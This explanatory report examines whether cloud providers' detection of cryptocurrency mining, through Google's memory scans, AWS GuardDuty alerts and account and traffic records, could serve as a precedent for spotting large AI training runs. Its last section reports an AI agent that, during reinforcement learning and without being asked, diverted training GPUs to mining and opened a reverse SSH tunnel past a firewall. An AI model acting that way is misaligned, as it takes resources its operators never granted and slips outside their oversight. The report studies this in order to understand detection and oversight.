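# Cloud Detection of Cryptocurrency Mining as a Precedent for Identifying AI Training

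## Mining, AI training and what a cloud provider can see

Cloud companies rent out computers, forbid or restrict their use for mining cryptocurrency, and run systems to detect it. These systems interest researchers in AI governance, who study how governments and companies should control AI. A company that can detect mining may also be able to detect that a customer is training a large AI model, perhaps without reading the customer's code or data. How similar the two problems are depends on how each job uses a machine and on what the machine's owner can observe from outside.

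### Mining and the people who do it

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records its transactions in a shared public ledger that no bank controls. Under *proof of work*, computers compete to add the next block of transactions, and the winner earns new coins. The contest relies on a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a fixed-length number that looks random. A miner hashes the block together with an arbitrary number and checks whether the result falls below a target. It almost never does, and nobody knows a shortcut, so the miner keeps trying new numbers, often millions of times a second.

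A machine mining alone might wait years for a reward, so most miners join a mining pool. *Miners in the Cloud* (Adeniran and Mohaisen, 2022) defines a pool as a group of miners who cooperate and split the rewards according to the computing power each contributed. The pool's server sends each machine a small piece of work, and the machine sends back its near-misses as evidence of effort. These messages are tiny and recur for as long as the program runs. The processor stays close to full load day and night because idle time earns nothing.

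Unauthorized mining means mining without the permission of the provider or of the account's owner, and three quite different people do it.

One kind of miner is an intruder who breaks into someone else's account and mines at the victim's expense, a crime known as cryptojacking. Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud, says the attacker usually gets hold of a password or key, creates as many virtual machines as the account's limits allow, installs mining software and joins the machines to a pool. In nearly all the cases that Microsoft's responders investigated, the account had no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). Victims ran up more than $300,000 in fees. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, a post from Amazon's cloud business, describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025. Within ten minutes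 of getting in, the intruders had miners running on every processor core. They also switched on a setting that blocks deletion of the machines, which victims had to find and turn off first.

Other miners open their own accounts and avoid paying by collecting free trials or using stolen cards. Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) describes similar abuse by a group that was inflating YouTube view counts rather than mining. The group obtained free computing through trial projects, start-up credits for fake companies and Google's developer communities. When Google's abuse team acted against the group, it quickly moved to the company's online training labs. Microsoft suggests that providers are more likely to catch trial abuse than an intruder working through a legitimate user's account.

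Finally, a customer may pay the bill and still mine in breach of the contract. This should be rare. Microsoft states that mining on cloud processors or graphics chips (GPUs) is not viable for anyone who pays for the machines, and it gives the $300,000 bills as an illustration. Its mining rates date from February 2023, and a jump in a coin's price could change the calculation for a while, but it still seems true that cloud mining is profitable because someone else pays for the computing.

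A developer who wanted to conceal a training run would look much more like this paying customer than like an intruder. The developer would have a genuine account and pay the bill, and there would be no victim to complain. Microsoft's and AWS's descriptions of mining, however, are mostly about intruders.

### Training, inference and compute thresholds

Training an AI model is also repetitive arithmetic, but of a different kind. A large language model consists of billions of parameters, which are numbers that start out random. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions were, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. A large run repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results with each other. This creates heavy traffic inside the data center, and saving a copy of the model produces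 very large files. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. It changes no parameters, each request usually occupies a small group of chips, and the load tends to rise and fall with the number of users.

Miners and AI developers want some of the same hardware. Microsoft names the Nvidia T4, V100 and A100 as the GPUs that intruders abuse most. When mining one offshoot of Ethereum, the A100 computed 175 million hashes a second, compared with 25 million for the T4. The intruders in the AWS campaign also targeted GPU and machine-learning machines, alongside ordinary ones. A provider therefore learns little from the order alone about whether a customer plans to mine or develop AI.

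Governments became interested in large training runs because computing power is one of the few inputs to an advanced model that outsiders can measure. In October 2023 the US government, in Executive Order 14110, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, where an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same number in its 2025 law on frontier AI, and the EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, would need some 8,000 years to reach 10^26, while 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

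Few organizations own that many chips, and AI developers often rent them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments enlist compute providers, the companies that rent out computing hardware, as intermediaries. The executive order had already set out to make US providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models.

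### What a provider can observe

A provider's information comes in layers, from paperwork down to the contents of the machine.

| Layer | Examples | Customer content? |
|---|---|---|
| Account and billing records | Who pays; which machines, how many, where and for how long; requests for higher limits; commands to create or delete machines | No |
| Traffic records | Addresses contacted, name lookups, volume and timing of data | No |
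| Machine telemetry | Power draw, processor use, memory traffic | No |
| Inside the machine | Running programs, files, memory, code, the body of messages | Yes |

The campaign AWS reported was visible at several of these layers. Account records showed commands from an unfamiliar network. The intruders checked how many machines the account could launch and tested their permissions with trial commands that launch nothing. Then they set up 14 groups that could each grow to 999 machines. Traffic records showed the machines contacting the addresses of a known mining pool. Inside the machines, a monitoring tool that customers can switch on can recognize a mining program as it runs.

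Microsoft lists similar oddities in account records. A user who has never created a machine suddenly creates many, GPUs appear in an account that never had any, and machines start up in regions the customer does not normally use. In one case the intruder did all the provisioning within three hours. A provider can notice all of this without opening a file. But these signs are evidence of a break-in more than of mining, and a customer who mined or trained a model from their own established account would show few of them.

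Traffic records give more direct evidence of mining. Microsoft treats a connection from a virtual machine to any mining pool as a strong sign of compromise. Adeniran and Mohaisen tested how much can be learned from such records alone. They searched an archive of DNS lookups (the queries a computer makes to translate a name into a numerical address) for matches between a public list of mining pools and the address ranges of cloud providers. They found 3,043 links across 24 providers, almost half of them at Amazon and Google. All the links led to just two pools. Because the archive held no message contents, they conceded that they could not establish intent, or even whether any mining was taking place. Their finding is largely compatible with Microsoft's approach, because a live connection is better evidence than an old lookup, and a provider can check it against everything else it knows about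 the account.

Machine telemetry comes from the hardware or from the hypervisor, the provider's software that creates virtual machines and runs beneath them. A miner's constant full load is visible in this telemetry. The provider can't always get detailed GPU figures, because on many rented GPU machines the customer's own system controls the chip directly and the figures come from a program that the customer may choose not to install. The provider can still measure power and count the bytes that cross its network switches.

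Content inspection means looking at what the customer stores or runs. An ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of the virtual machines it runs, so a provider could scan that memory for a signature, a known pattern such as a fragment of a mining program's code. This is content inspection even if the scan is fully automated. Examining the list of running programs is also content inspection, as is reading network messages rather than just counting them. Content-blind detection uses only account and billing records, traffic records and telemetry.

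Confidential computing puts a technical barrier at roughly the same place. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, so a provider reading the memory gets only scrambled data. The provider still knows who rented the machine and for how long, how much power it draws and how much data it sends. The hardware can also sign a statement of what software it loaded, which lets an outsider check the software without trusting the machine's owner. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, customers could use this technology to prove particular facts about a job to a regulator while keeping the rest secret.

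Heim and colleagues think that, without such proofs, a provider can probably still use billing information and basic data on hardware use to work out what type of job a customer is running (workload classification) and how much computing it has consumed. The amount is easier to determine. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours used and the chips' top speed gives an upper limit, whatever code the customer runs. The type is less certain. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could develop techniques to identify it, but they did not report a working system, and they listed resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. They also said that providers could not learn finer details, such as what kind of data went into a model or whether the developer ran a certain safety test, without direct access to code and data.

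### How to measure a detector's mistakes

Any detector will miss some of its targets and flag some innocent jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider runs 10,000 machines and 100 of them are mining. The *base rate*, the share of all workloads that are targets, is 1%. A detector flags 90 of the 100 miners, so its *recall* is 90%. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 innocent machines, so its *false-positive rate* is 1%. Its *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, is 90 out of 189, or 48%. Slightly more than half of its alarms are false, despite its high recall and low false-positive rate.

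The general relation is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If only 10 of the 10,000 machines were mining, the same detector would flag 9 of them along with about 100 machines that weren't mining, and its precision would drop to 8%. Accuracy, the share of all machines that a detector judges correctly, can hide this problem. In this example, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

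### How common mining is

Published figures on cloud mining mostly count what intruders do with compromised machines, not the share of all rented machines that are mining, so they do not supply this base rate. In November 2021 Google Cloud looked at 50 recently compromised machines on its platform and found that 43 (86%) were mining. Some machines had more than one use, with 10% scanning the internet for other vulnerable systems and 8% attacking other targets.

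Later shares are lower. Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Report H2 2024* (2024) put mining at 58.8% of intrusions in the first half of 2024, down from 65% in the previous half-year. The samples may be small. The shares for all four 2024 categories are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that Google counted 17 cases, or perhaps 34. In December 2025, attackers rushed to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software. *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* (2026), from the security company Wiz, identified more than 60 attack campaigns in about a week. Mining was the most common purpose, at 40%, though this is a share of campaigns and not of accounts.

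The answer also depends on whose cases are counted. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) mentions intruders who installed miners within about 48 hours of the React2Shell announcement. But the report also sorts the cloud cases of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, by the attackers' aims, and there 73% involve data theft and mining is not a category. One likely reason is that companies call in outside investigators when they lose data, but seldom for a miner they can delete themselves. Intruders also have a newer way to make money from a stolen account. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, describes underground markets for stolen access to AI models, which have left victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands.

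## The argument from mining detection and the views on it

The comparison between mining and AI training comes from a policy comment on export controls. By late 2023 the US government had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, asked for advice about this gap. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, recommended against a general ban. (IaaS means renting out computing hardware.) They proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme modeled on banks' identity checks. Compute providers would verify every customer whose rented computing reached 10^26 operations and turn away those on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist.

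The scheme works only if providers notice when a customer trains a very large model. Heim and Egan therefore attached a five-page appendix, which they described as early research, on how a provider could detect such training. It covers how much computing a customer uses and what the customer uses it for. Mining comes up at the end, in the last of six items about use.

### The argument step by step

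In that item Heim and Egan wrote that AWS and other providers use "hypervisor-based detection of crypto mining" and restrict mining under their terms of service. They added that providers may have systems for catching fraud, such as hackers using stolen API keys (the passwords that programs use). They acknowledged that detecting large training runs would take different mechanisms, but said that the existing ones "serve as a proof of principle." They gave no source for the statement about AWS and no error rate.

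This is only a few lines, and Heim and Egan did not present it as a formal argument. But for mining detection to show that providers could detect training, something like the following has to hold:

1. Compute providers detect mining on the machines they rent out.
2. They do so without reading customer content.
3. They do so accurately enough to act on the result.
4. AI training is at least as distinctive as mining.
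5. Therefore, compute providers could detect AI training without reading customer content, and accurately enough to act.

There is little doubt that providers detect mining, at least by intruders.

It is less clear that providers detect mining without reading customer content. Elsewhere in the comment, Heim and Egan recommend "non-invasive, abstract metrics" that providers already hold, and they say that their KYC scheme would not need access to a customer's code or data. But detection through the hypervisor may still involve reading content, since a hypervisor can read a machine's memory. If AWS's detector scans memory for mining code, it is a precedent for automated content inspection. Another of Heim and Egan's indicators has a similar problem. They note that a provider's diagnostic tools can show which compute kernel (a small program that runs on the chip) a customer is using. That would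 be good evidence of training, but identifying a customer's program comes close to reading it.

Heim and Egan say that providers restrict mining, which implies that the providers' detectors are accurate enough to justify restricting a customer. The accuracy needed depends on what happens after an alarm. A customer whose machine is suspended by mistake can complain and get it back, but a mistaken report to a government is harder to undo. Heim and Egan wanted indicators that catch every large training run and ignore everything else, and they set out to show that providers could come close to this. The appendix contains no measurements, however, so this part of the argument is supported only by its plausibility.

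They focus mostly on showing that training is distinctive. A training run needs fast connections among all its chips, whereas inference can run on copies of the model spread over several data centers. A training cluster exchanges little data with the outside world, while an inference cluster sends a steady stream of replies to many different addresses. The chips in a training run also tend to do the same thing at the same time, so power use and network traffic should rise and fall together across the cluster.

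These signs separate training from inference, which is probably the harder part of the job, but they don't show that training is as easy to spot as mining. A miner in a pool has to contact the pool, and a provider can keep a list of pool addresses, but training doesn't require contact with any outside party. Heim and Egan rely partly on the absence of outside contact, but a long scientific simulation can have just as little. A coin's rules also fix the calculation a miner must perform to get paid, whereas AI developers change their training methods all the time.

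Some of the proposed signs may also be less reliable than they seem. *Governing Through the Cloud* lists numerical precision, meaning how many bits the chips use to store each number, as a way to tell AI from most scientific computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers precision an unreliable way to tell training from inference, because training does not always need higher precision. At least one company has trained large language models with 8-bit numbers. A better sign would be whether the model's parameters keep changing, which happens in training but not in inference. The same paper rates a monitor for such changes as moderately feasible and less than three years away. But the monitor would need access to the memory the customer is using, which raises the question of content again.

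Heim and Egan's broader case is that a cloud provider would probably notice any training run of 10^26 operations. They calculated that such a run would occupy about 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days and cost at least $350 million to rent, at $5 per chip per hour. They thought that fewer than a dozen organizations worked at this scale. At the time, a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, and providers often built large clusters for a particular customer. Their conclusion seems right for 2023, and it does not depend on the mining example. That example supports the smaller point that providers already monitor what customers do with their machines and act on what they find.

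### Adapting what providers already run

Heim and Egan did "not see significant technical challenges" in detecting runs of this size. The strongest form of their case is that a provider already has nearly everything it needs except the finished detector. It meters chip-hours for billing and tracks power and network traffic to keep its clusters running properly. It also checks for forbidden uses of its machines, and customers keep renting them despite this. A training run of this size is also much larger and rarer than a miner on a hijacked virtual machine, so the provider can rule out almost all of its customers from the start.

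Few people seem to have discussed the mining comparison in print since 2024. The clearest exception is *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which supports the comparison and calls the detection of covert mining "a conceptually very similar problem" to detecting hidden training. It refers to 2019 work by Gangwal and colleagues, who looked for covert mining by applying standard machine-learning models to hardware performance counters, which tally events inside a chip. Rahman and Tajdari used a similar method to detect training, with nine routine GPU readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use, and reported 98.2% accuracy at telling training from other work.

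Gangwal and colleagues expected that a miner might escape detection by limiting the mining program, but would then earn less. Rahman and Tajdari think a developer faces a similar tradeoff, because disguising a training run slows it down. The analogy is useful but limited. A miner works for money and would stop if evasion reduced earnings enough, whereas a developer might accept a slower run to keep a project secret. Heim and colleagues also expected some customers to have political or criminal reasons to avoid oversight, as well as financial ones.

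Rahman and Tajdari's support also differs in kind from the original argument. Heim and Egan pointed to systems that AWS and others run on real customers, while Gangwal and colleagues' detector was academic research. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that one general method can work on both problems, but they don't show that a provider could convert its existing mining detector, which may work quite differently. Their cloud scenario also assumes that the provider would take its readings from underlying software that the customer does not control, but on many rented GPU machines the detailed readings come from the customer's own system.

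### What the industry groups say providers lack

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that providers report foreign customers who train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Several trade groups replied that providers did not have the information to do so. They were responding to the proposed rule, not to Heim and Egan, but if they are right, some step in the argument from mining is wrong.

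BSA (2024), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, said most directly that providers have a "lack of technical ability" to distinguish the purposes for which customers use large amounts of computing. BSA had an interest in saying this, since it wanted the government to make customers do the reporting. But the statement is a little more credible because it conceded a weakness in BSA's own proposal, which was to apply the rule only above a fixed amount of computing, such as 10^26 operations. A threshold like that would also catch some customers who used the computing for something other than training AI, because providers couldn't tell the two groups apart.

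The US-China Business Council (USCBC) represents more than 270 American companies that do business in China, including cloud providers. It said that providers "generally do not have visibility into their customers' workloads," and that this is deliberate, because customers keep extremely sensitive data on rented machines and would not do so if the provider could look at it. On this view, customers are paying partly for that privacy, so a better detector would make the product worse. USCBC also pointed out that the rule would require providers to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, although they have no access to customers' models and no way to evaluate them.

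That last point is strong, and mining detection doesn't address it. A mining detector only has to establish that a machine is mining. The proposed rule concerned the abilities of a model that might not exist yet, and providers can't determine those from power draw or network traffic. Heim and colleagues conceded much the same about the finer details of a training run. The groups also argued that federal privacy law would forbid some of the reports, but that is separate from whether providers could produce them.

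The trade groups could add, although they did not put it this way, that a provider reporting a training run is reporting on its own customer. When a provider finds a cryptojacker, the customer is the victim and is usually glad to hear about it.

The broader claim about visibility is harder to accept. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. They were told that providers often already collect measurements from clusters and individual machines, and use them to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research based on such data. Six interviews is a small sample, but together with the published research it is enough to show that providers have some visibility into workloads. USCBC probably meant that providers cannot see the content of customers' work, which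 would be compatible with the interviews. BSA's claim is about the purposes of that work, so it conflicts more directly with Heim and Egan. But BSA may have meant only that providers had no tested method they would rely on for a government report, which was a reasonable claim in April 2024.

The industry groups also asked for credit for their efforts against abuse. The proposed rule would have excused providers from some identity checks if they ran a good program to deter misuse of their machines. BSA applauded this exemption and said such practices improve security more than collecting customer information does. Running such a program requires some monitoring for misuse, so the groups were not claiming that providers see nothing.

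### Classification as a first filter

Two months before the comment, the same two researchers had proposed a more cautious use of workload classification, in which nobody relies on the detector alone. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in October, Egan and Heim (2023) wrote that confidentiality clauses stop providers from learning exactly what a customer is doing. Providers can ask customers about their plans, but will find the answers hard to check. Egan and Heim therefore treated measurements such as chip-hours as "preliminary indicators prompting further checks." Among other things, they wanted providers to look for customers whose usage did not fit their stated purpose, such as one who claims to be running a finished model but seems to be training a new one.

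Heim and colleagues, including both of them, turned this into a procedure in 2024. The provider first lists the hardware arrangements it sells that could train a frontier model efficiently, of which there may be few. It runs or simulates known jobs on each arrangement and records the telemetry. It uses these records to set simple thresholds or train a classifier, then tests them. When a customer requests one of the listed arrangements, the provider verifies the customer's identity and collects a declaration of what the hardware is for. It then runs the classifier on the customer's jobs to check whether they match the declaration. Staff investigate further if the result is unclear.

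The procedure is partly a response to error rates. Researchers had reported about 95% accuracy in classifying AI jobs, and Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate could be too high in production if a mistake meant a false report to a regulator. In a hypothetical case, a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of a provider's 2,000 innocent AI chip customers would raise 100 false alarms. If only 40 of those customers rent clusters large enough for frontier training, and the provider ignores the rest, the number falls to two. A provider can tolerate two awkward phone calls to customers, but two false reports to the government may still be too many. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

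The declaration also changes the detector's task. A mining detector has to recognize mining among everything else customers run, while a provider with a declaration only has to check whether a job looks like the one the customer described. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) explores this difference using the electric current that feeds a GPU. It compares a classifier that learned from labeled examples of training with a detector that was given no examples of training, disguised work or non-AI work before the test. The second detector can't recognize training. It can only flag a job that departs from the patterns it learned. If this approach works well, the mining precedent will matter less, because providers will not need to know reliably what training looks like.

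Mining detection fits the procedure fairly well in one respect, because contact with a mining pool gives a provider a reason to examine the rest of the account. This looks more like a filter followed by an investigation than a detector whose result is final. So one could accept mining as a precedent for the procedure without assuming that the classifier for AI training will be as good as the one for mining.

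The procedure is weakest at the follow-up. Heim and colleagues say little about what staff should do when a customer insists the declaration is true. Egan and Heim suggest asking for further assurances, but a customer who lied in the declaration can lie again. Eventually someone has to look at the customer's content, or the customer has to prove what the job was, and the confidential-computing methods for such proofs were not ready for production use in 2024. The procedure will probably work well for honest and careless customers, but its success against a determined liar depends on how hard the classifier is to fool, as it does with the simpler approach.

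*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of unsolved technical questions, asks whether large training runs can be detected while "retaining developer privacy," and whether classifiers can reliably sort jobs into training, inference and non-AI work. It describes two tasks. The first is to turn the general data that providers already collect into methods that keep working as hardware, software and algorithms change. The second is to handle customers who add noise to their use of the machines or split a job among several accounts, providers or clusters. Heim and Egan had already raised the problem of split jobs, and suggested that providers compare records using cryptography that reveals only the customers they have in common.

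In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described classification as accurate in cooperative clouds but called its resistance to deliberate evasion "undemonstrated." Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published tests against 20 families of disguise, though these don't settle whether classification can withstand deliberate evasion.

### Where the positions part

Everyone in this debate accepts that a provider can count chip-hours. BSA's preferred rule and Heim and Egan's KYC scheme both start from a threshold of 10^26 operations. The dispute is about what a provider can learn beyond how much compute a customer uses.

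Heim and Egan's argument depends on at least some mining detection working without access to customer content. If the most effective systems turn out to read memory or files, USCBC's point about what customers will accept becomes much stronger, and the precedent would support a kind of monitoring that Heim and Egan said they did not want.

The positions also differ on how many mistakes are tolerable. A provider that only wants to know which customers to call can use a detector that makes too many mistakes to be used for filing reports. Rahman and Tajdari note that it also matters who runs the detector. A regulator looking for covert training would set it to catch every case, while a provider would set it to avoid bothering good customers.

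Some customers may try to disguise their training. Supporters of adapting existing systems expect the cost of a disguise to deter most of them, and they can point to the similar cost for miners. Anyone who relies on customers' declarations has to explain what happens when a declaration is false. The cost of a disguise can be measured for both mining and training.

It is also unclear how far success in detecting mining carries over to detecting training. Mining repeats a fixed calculation and often involves contact with a known outside party, while training uses a changing set of methods that can resemble inference. Rahman and Tajdari think the two problems are alike, but BSA denied that providers could tell such purposes apart at all.

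Finally, providers have their own reasons to look for miners, who cost them money by running up bills that victims dispute and by using free trials. They have less reason to look for customers training large models, who are among their best customers. Heim and Egan proposed to address this with a legal requirement on providers, while BSA wanted any duty to report to fall on the customers instead.

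## How providers find mining in practice

The argument from mining detection depends on at least one working system finding miners without reading what customers store or run. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all publicly described how they detect mining. Google's best-documented detector reads the memory of customers' machines, Amazon works mostly from traffic and account records, and Microsoft has offered a detector for office computers that raises alerts based only on processor measurements. Some systems therefore do detect mining without reading customers' content, but Google's detector, which best fits Heim and Egan's phrase "hypervisor-based detection", does read it.

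### Google's memory scans

Virtual Machine Threat Detection, part of Google Cloud's security service, Security Command Center, looks for mining software, rootkits (programs that hide inside an operating system) and other malware. Google built it into the hypervisor, so customers don't have to install anything and an intruder inside the virtual machine can't easily disable it. Google's launch announcement, Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, called it the first "agentless memory scanning" from a major cloud provider. "Agentless" means that no monitoring program runs inside the customer's machine.

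The hypervisor scans each virtual machine immediately after the customer creates it and every 30 minutes from then on. It reads the memory while the machine keeps running and uses none of the machine's own processor time. The service then analyzes five kinds of information:

- the names of the applications that are running
- how much processor time each process uses
- hashes of memory pages
- readings from the processor's performance counters
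- information about the machine code that the processor has executed

It compares these with the signatures of known mining programs. When it finds a match, it tries to identify the process responsible and sends the customer a high-severity alert.

The matching works in two ways. The first is to compute a hash of each memory page, a small block of typically four kilobytes, and check it against hashes taken from known mining software. Changing a single byte of a page changes its hash completely, so a match is strong evidence, but a modified miner may not match. The second method uses YARA rules, a common format for describing patterns of bytes. Google gives the example of proof-of-work constants, which are fixed numbers that a mining program needs for its calculation. Because the coin's rules fix the calculation, a modified miner will usually still contain these constants. Other software that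 uses the same hash function might contain them too, which is probably one reason Google has a separate alert for cases where both methods agree.

Both methods are a fairly mild form of content inspection. Comparing hashes reveals only whether a page is on Google's list. Google also says that automated systems process the data and that the service analyzes only what it needs to detect threats. Most customers would mind this much less than an engineer reading their files. But Google says the service takes the contents of memory as input, and the service already uses its access to detect more than mining. It checks the operating system's memory for rootkits and copies customers' disks to search them for malware. Google could add signatures for other software in the same way, so the limits on what it looks for are a matter of policy.

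A hypervisor runs virtual processors and normally has no record of which programs are using them. To list applications and their processor time, it almost certainly has to read tables that the customer's operating system keeps in memory, so these inputs are less like telemetry than they sound. The performance counters are real telemetry, but both documented methods match patterns in memory, and Google describes no mining alert that relies on counters alone.

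The service doesn't cover Confidential VMs, which are Google's machines with encrypted memory. Google's explanation is that the service can't scan memory it can't read. Google still has telemetry and traffic records for those machines, and it could have kept partial coverage if those records were enough for this detector. The exclusion may also have a commercial reason, since Peacock presented it as a way to preserve customers' trust. The service also has limited coverage of miners that run on Windows, and none on Arm processors.

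Customers had to opt in when the service launched. Google now turns it on automatically for organizations with the Premium version of Security Command Center, though they can turn it off. Google is confident enough in its mining detection to offer some customers credits for attacks it misses. This arrangement works well against intruders, because customers want to know about them, but it would do little against a customer who was breaking the rules and could turn it off. Google presumably has other ways to catch free-trial abuse and breaches of contract, but like the other large providers it publishes little about them, so the public can mostly examine only the products that protect customers from other people.

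The timing of the scans would matter less for AI training than it does for mining. A miner that starts just after one scan can run for half an hour before the next, which is long enough to do a lot of mining if an intruder creates hundreds of machines. A 60-day training run would span almost 2,900 scans.

### Amazon's traffic and account records

Amazon's detector, GuardDuty, starts with records from outside the virtual machine. According to AWS, these include the addresses a machine exchanges data with (flow logs), its DNS queries, and the commands issued in the account. Customers can also turn on an agent that runs inside the machine.

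The most direct mining alerts do little more than check whether a machine has contacted a listed address or domain. AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* describes one for EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, that uses flow logs to flag contact with an address associated with Bitcoin or another cryptocurrency. Another uses DNS logs to do the same for domain names. A third uses a model that scores domains by reputation, which may catch some mining pools that nobody has listed yet. The lists of addresses come from outside suppliers and from AWS's own research, including MadPot, a network of decoy machines that attract attackers.

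None of these alerts proves that a machine is mining. A company that manages cryptocurrency or otherwise takes part in a blockchain can also trigger them. AWS tells such customers to write a rule that suppresses the alert for that machine. Alerts based on flow logs don't work for IPv6, the newer form of internet address.

GuardDuty can also flag abnormal behavior, such as a machine using a network port for the first time or sending unusually large amounts of data to one destination, or a user issuing commands that are odd for the account. These alerts help find break-ins but provide little information about what the machine is doing.

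The optional agent gives GuardDuty much more information. AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types* includes an alert for running a program file associated with mining. The agent can also identify which process contacted a pool, so the customer knows what to delete. This is content inspection, and AWS leaves full command lines out of the alerts because they may contain private information. According to AWS's *Findings that invoke GuardDuty-initiated malware scan*, some alerts automatically start a search of the machine's disks for malware, so suspicious traffic records can also lead GuardDuty to inspect content.

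A customer can still get the address, DNS and account alerts without the agent. This makes basic GuardDuty the best evidence that a provider can detect mining without reading customer content, since it is a product of one of the largest cloud companies and monitors real customers' machines. But its mining-specific alerts depend on lists of cryptocurrency addresses, which an AI developer has no reason to contact.

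AWS has a separate process for customers who want to mine openly. They need written approval, and their application has to describe the purpose, the type of mining, the number of machines and the planned infrastructure. AWS then monitors the approved mining and checks, among other things, that it still follows the prescribed architecture, but doesn't explain how it checks. The process resembles the declaration procedure that Heim and colleagues proposed for AI, and may be a closer precedent for it than the detector is, because it deals with the provider's own paying customers.

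### The campaign of November 2025

In a mining campaign that AWS reported in late 2025, the intruders' unusual account activity and their contact with mining pools each triggered alerts. AWS says a newer feature then linked these signals into a single critical alert about a group of compromised machines.

AWS's *GuardDuty finding types* lists flow logs, DNS logs, the agent's detections and malware scans as possible inputs to that combined alert. The basic version of GuardDuty includes the alert, so a customer can receive it without the agent, although AWS strongly recommends using the agent. The equivalent alert for containers, which are packaged programs that can run without the customer managing a whole virtual machine, requires the agent. This mattered in this campaign because the intruders used containers heavily, sometimes creating more than 50 container clusters in one attack.

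The pool addresses were more useful for spotting miners than some general advice. AWS's guide suggests watching for connections on common mining ports such as 3333. The container miners in this campaign used port 17155, so a check for port 3333 would have missed them.

AWS's engineers also played a part, recognizing the campaign when they found similar techniques in several customers' accounts. A single victim could not have made that comparison, but a provider sees all of its customers. Being able to compare accounts would also help a provider notice a training run that a developer had split among several of them, provided the accounts had something in common.

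The intruders needed only ten minutes to start mining, but AWS does not say how long it took to detect them, only that it "quickly alerted customers." The Hacker News (2025) reported that Amazon's systems first detected the activity on November 2, the date AWS gives for the start of the campaign. If both dates are right, AWS noticed on the first day.

The campaign may have begun, unnoticed, before its reported start that day. The intruders' container image, the package that held their mining program, was available four days earlier, on October 29. AWS counted more than 100,000 downloads of the image, but the number of victims may be smaller because one attack can start the same image many times.

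Detection also didn't end the campaign, which AWS still described as ongoing when it published its report in December. AWS alerts its customers and recommends what to do, but it holds them responsible for securing the part of the system where these attacks happen. For AI training, a provider or a regulator would have to decide in advance who acts on an alert, because the customer wouldn't want to.

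### An AI agent that mined during its own training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a stranger case. A team affiliated with Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud providers, trained ROME, an AI model that writes code and carries out tasks with software tools. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries tasks and the training process rewards success, ROME could run commands inside restricted test environments.

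Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations kept coming back at irregular times and in several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its own telemetry and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the model was using tools and running code. In the logs, the team found that the model itself had started the commands that caused the traffic. It had diverted some of its training GPUs to cryptocurrency mining. In another incident, it opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside the network that lets an outside computer get past the firewall. No task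 prompt included a request for mining or tunneling, and the tasks didn't require either.

*Let It Flow* doesn't name the coin or say how long the mining lasted, how many GPUs it used, or whether the model earned anything. The central claim still seems well supported, because the team matched independent firewall records with its own logs over several runs.

A network monitor detected mining on machines that were busy with AI training. Processor load might not have revealed it, since training also keeps GPUs busy. This is some evidence that mining can be detected from network traffic even when it shares machines with a much larger AI job. A managed firewall can check addresses, read the body of messages or do both, and *Let It Flow* doesn't explain which of these caught the miner, so it isn't clear whether the detection was content-blind.

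The team also couldn't tell from the firewall who was mining. To find out, it needed detailed logs of what the model had done, which are customer content. The team had those logs and good reason to use them. A provider that suspected a covert training run would probably need similar logs, but they would belong to the customer under suspicion.

### Does AWS detect mining from the hypervisor?

Heim and Egan wrote that AWS and other providers detect mining from the hypervisor, but AWS's published descriptions of GuardDuty don't support this. They mention flow logs, DNS queries, account logs, the optional agent and malware scans, but no detector in the hypervisor.

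AWS has also ruled out the method that Google uses, at least on its Nitro System, the combination of custom hardware and hypervisor that runs EC2 machines. AWS says there is "no mechanism for any system or person" to access the memory of those machines, which excludes automated scans as well as employees. The EC2 user guide repeats the statement in *Isolate data from your own operators*. The restriction is more believable because it inconveniences AWS. When a machine has certain rare faults, AWS's engineers can't examine it in place and have to reproduce the problem with the customer on separate hardware.

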